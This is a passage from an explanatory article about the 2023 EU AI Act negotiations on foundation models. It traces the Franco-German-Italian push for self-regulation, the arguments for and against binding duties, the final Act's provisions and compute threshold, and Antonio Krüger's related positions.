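LAION also wanted the EU to build large public supercomputers for AI research. One of its founders, Christoph Schuhmann, told Hahn that Europe should plan for machines with around 100,000 chips. Krüger and his co-authors called for data centres of the same size in their 2025 white paper, but his support for public computing power dates back to at least 2023.

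Krüger's signature shows that he agreed with the letter's general direction, but not necessarily with every sentence. Several supporters of that letter signed a second one later that year, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, but his name is not on it. The second letter urged legislators to regulate applications rather than open-source foundation models, which is close to what Germany, France and Italy soon demanded. Krüger may have disagreed with it, or nobody may have asked him to sign.

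### How the talks broke down

The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for foundation models, and the Council revised its position on such rules several times. Under Slovenia's presidency, it wanted duties to begin only when someone used such AI for a regulated purpose. Under the Czech presidency, it proposed the full high-risk duties for general-purpose AI that could be put to high-risk uses. In June 2023, the Parliament added separate duties for all foundation models, whatever their use, as Taylor Wessing (2023) recounts.

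After the trilogue on 24 October, a compromise seemed close in which some obligations would apply to all foundation models and more would apply to the most powerful. Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the governments, presented a draft on 5 November. A few days later, Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of a Council working group. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing dates the breakdown to 9 November, and *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) dates it to 10 November.

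Both accounts attribute the reversal to pressure from two European developers of foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The companies feared that strict rules would put them even further behind American and Chinese competitors.

On 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. Developers would publish model cards, which are data sheets describing a model, its intended uses and the results of tests for bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

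The next day, the Commission offered a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept binding duties in a softer form. Fortune (2023) judged the text weaker than what the Parliament wanted.

| Text | Duties for all foundation models | Duties for the most powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Documentation, risk reduction, tests by independent experts | The same |
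| Spanish draft, 5 November | Documentation, proof of compliance with copyright law | Also registration, an assessment of systemic risks, audits |
| Joint paper, 18 November | Model cards under a code of conduct | The same |
| Commission, 19 November | Binding model cards | Also monitoring duties |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Also safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

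Opponents of the joint paper responded within days. On 26 November, the science and democracy organisation Atomium warned the leaders of the three countries in an open letter that companies regulating themselves might put profit before public safety (Davies, 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*). On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government, saying that a weakened or failed AI Act would be a "historic failure". Krüger is not known to have signed either letter.

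The final trilogue began on 6 December. Taylor Wessing reported that the two sides reached agreement late on 8 December, after 36 hours of negotiations. The three governments had not prevented binding rules. Law professor Philipp Hacker told a Science Media Center briefing on 7 December that the compromise was probably based on a new Spanish proposal from 28 November.

### Should the law regulate the model or its use?

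The three governments argued that the risk comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. A developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a language model, and strict requirements for the model would also make harmless uses more expensive. By contrast, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants knows what its product is for and can test it on real CVs.

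Their second argument was that European developers had less money, data and computing power than OpenAI or Google, and that Aleph Alpha and Mistral were just starting to catch up. The industry association Bitkom (2023) also warned against rushing the law. Krüger had cited the GDPR as a success, but Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said it still caused legal uncertainty after five years.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argued for regulating models at the December briefing. She compared a foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. It would make little sense to force every household to install a filter without cleaning up the spring. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, every product built on it may have the same bias, and a company that only rents access to the model may be unable to find or fix it.

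Wachter also used the governments' point about unforeseeable uses to argue against their position. She said that if a technology has so many uses that its own developer cannot estimate the risks, that is a reason to consider it high-risk. She still wanted duties for the companies that build products on a model and for the people who use them.

In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Monde, 2023), Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other specialists argued that European industry also had an interest in binding rules. They said a voluntary code would leave carmakers and medical companies responsible for faults in models they had not built. They thought binding rules would also help new European developers, because compliance would serve as a mark of trust.

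Hacker doubted that the cost would hold these developers back. Citing a new study by the think tank The Future Society, he said that a top model cost about €60 million to develop and that complying with rules like the Parliament's would add about 1 per cent. The study was not neutral, since Nicolas Miailhe, who co-wrote the Le Monde article, had founded the think tank. The figure also applies only to very large models. A university group that trains a small open-source model, the kind of developer LAION wanted to protect, has a much smaller budget, so the same paperwork would take a larger share of it.

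The two sides were partly talking about different faults. With recruitment software, for example, only the company that sells it can check whether its ranking suits a particular job, but that company depends on the developer of the underlying model to say what went into the training data. This is a reason to divide the duties between them, but it leaves open whether the developer's duties should be binding.

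The governments had the weaker case on that question. Hacker pointed out that Twitter had left a voluntary EU code when Elon Musk lost interest in it. Bareis called the proposal a declaration of lofty principles without outside checks or sanctions. This was slightly unfair, because the joint paper did allow for eventual sanctions, though a developer could have broken the code more than once before facing any.

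### What his earlier principles imply

Krüger's earlier principles point in both directions. This is an inference, because neither his 2020 interview nor his 2022 essay mentions foundation models.

His view that rules should depend on how people use AI fits the position of the three governments, which said much the same about foundation models as he had said about book recommendations and medical devices. His 2022 warning against narrowing the room for innovation also fits, and he had welcomed certification specifically for high-risk applications.

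Krüger's demand for transparency supports the case for binding duties. A bank that builds its software on another company's language model needs to know how the developer trained and tested the model to find out whether it tends to disadvantage certain loan applicants. The joint paper's model cards would have provided some of this information, but the bank would have had little recourse if the developer left out something important. Krüger's own comparison is with flight recorders, which airliners carry because the law requires them to.

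He also expected other countries to copy European rules. The joint paper based its code on principles the G7 countries had already agreed on, so Europe would have had little law of its own on foundation models for others to copy.

The April letter is better evidence than these general principles because it deals with foundation models directly. It is consistent with a compromise that puts light duties on most models and stricter ones on the riskiest. But its supporters did not have to choose between a law and a code of conduct, which was the main question in November.

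### What the final Act requires

The final Act includes part of what LAION asked for. A general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 53, its provider must write technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

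Open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties if their parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public. Their providers must still deal with copyright and summarise the training data. Hacker had argued at the briefing that open-source models should meet the same minimum standards as others, since people can misuse them just as easily.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must tell the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below the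 threshold to the group.

The threshold was a compromise as well. Spain had first suggested 10^26 operations, which Hacker thought would miss GPT-4 and the other leading models of 2023. He preferred 10^24. Computing power is easy to measure before a model reaches the market but only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of training.

DFKI now has a practical interest in where this threshold is set. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). The 100-billion-parameter model that the SOOFI consortium plans would therefore cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens, if it uses all its parameters for every token. With fewer tokens, it could benefit from the open-source exemption, the kind of relief Krüger supported in 2023.

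The strictest duties depend on a model's power rather than its use, which departs from the principle Krüger set out in 2020. The letter he signed in 2023 is more compatible with this approach, because it lists computing power as one source of risk.

### Enforcement since 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A month earlier, more than 45 business leaders had asked the Commission for a two-year pause, according to BeBeez. The EU later postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

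A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Aleph Alpha and Mistral signed, but Meta refused.

The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises these providers directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will use them. In September 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Regeln in Europa* called the Act a blueprint,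 the word Krüger had used in 2020, but asked whether it would work.

### His part in the International AI Safety Report

Krüger has also advised on general-purpose AI outside the EU. The German government nominated him to the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what such AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Governments commissioned the report after an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The summit took place in early November 2023, days before the talks in Brussels broke down. In April, Krüger had supported a global meeting and hoped that the US and China would take part, and both attended the summit.

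Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had argued in Le Monde for binding duties, chairs the report. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide on the content, and the report does not recommend particular laws. Krüger's seat on the panel therefore does not show that he agrees with the report's findings or with Bengio's view of the AI Act. He is not known to have commented publicly on the findings.
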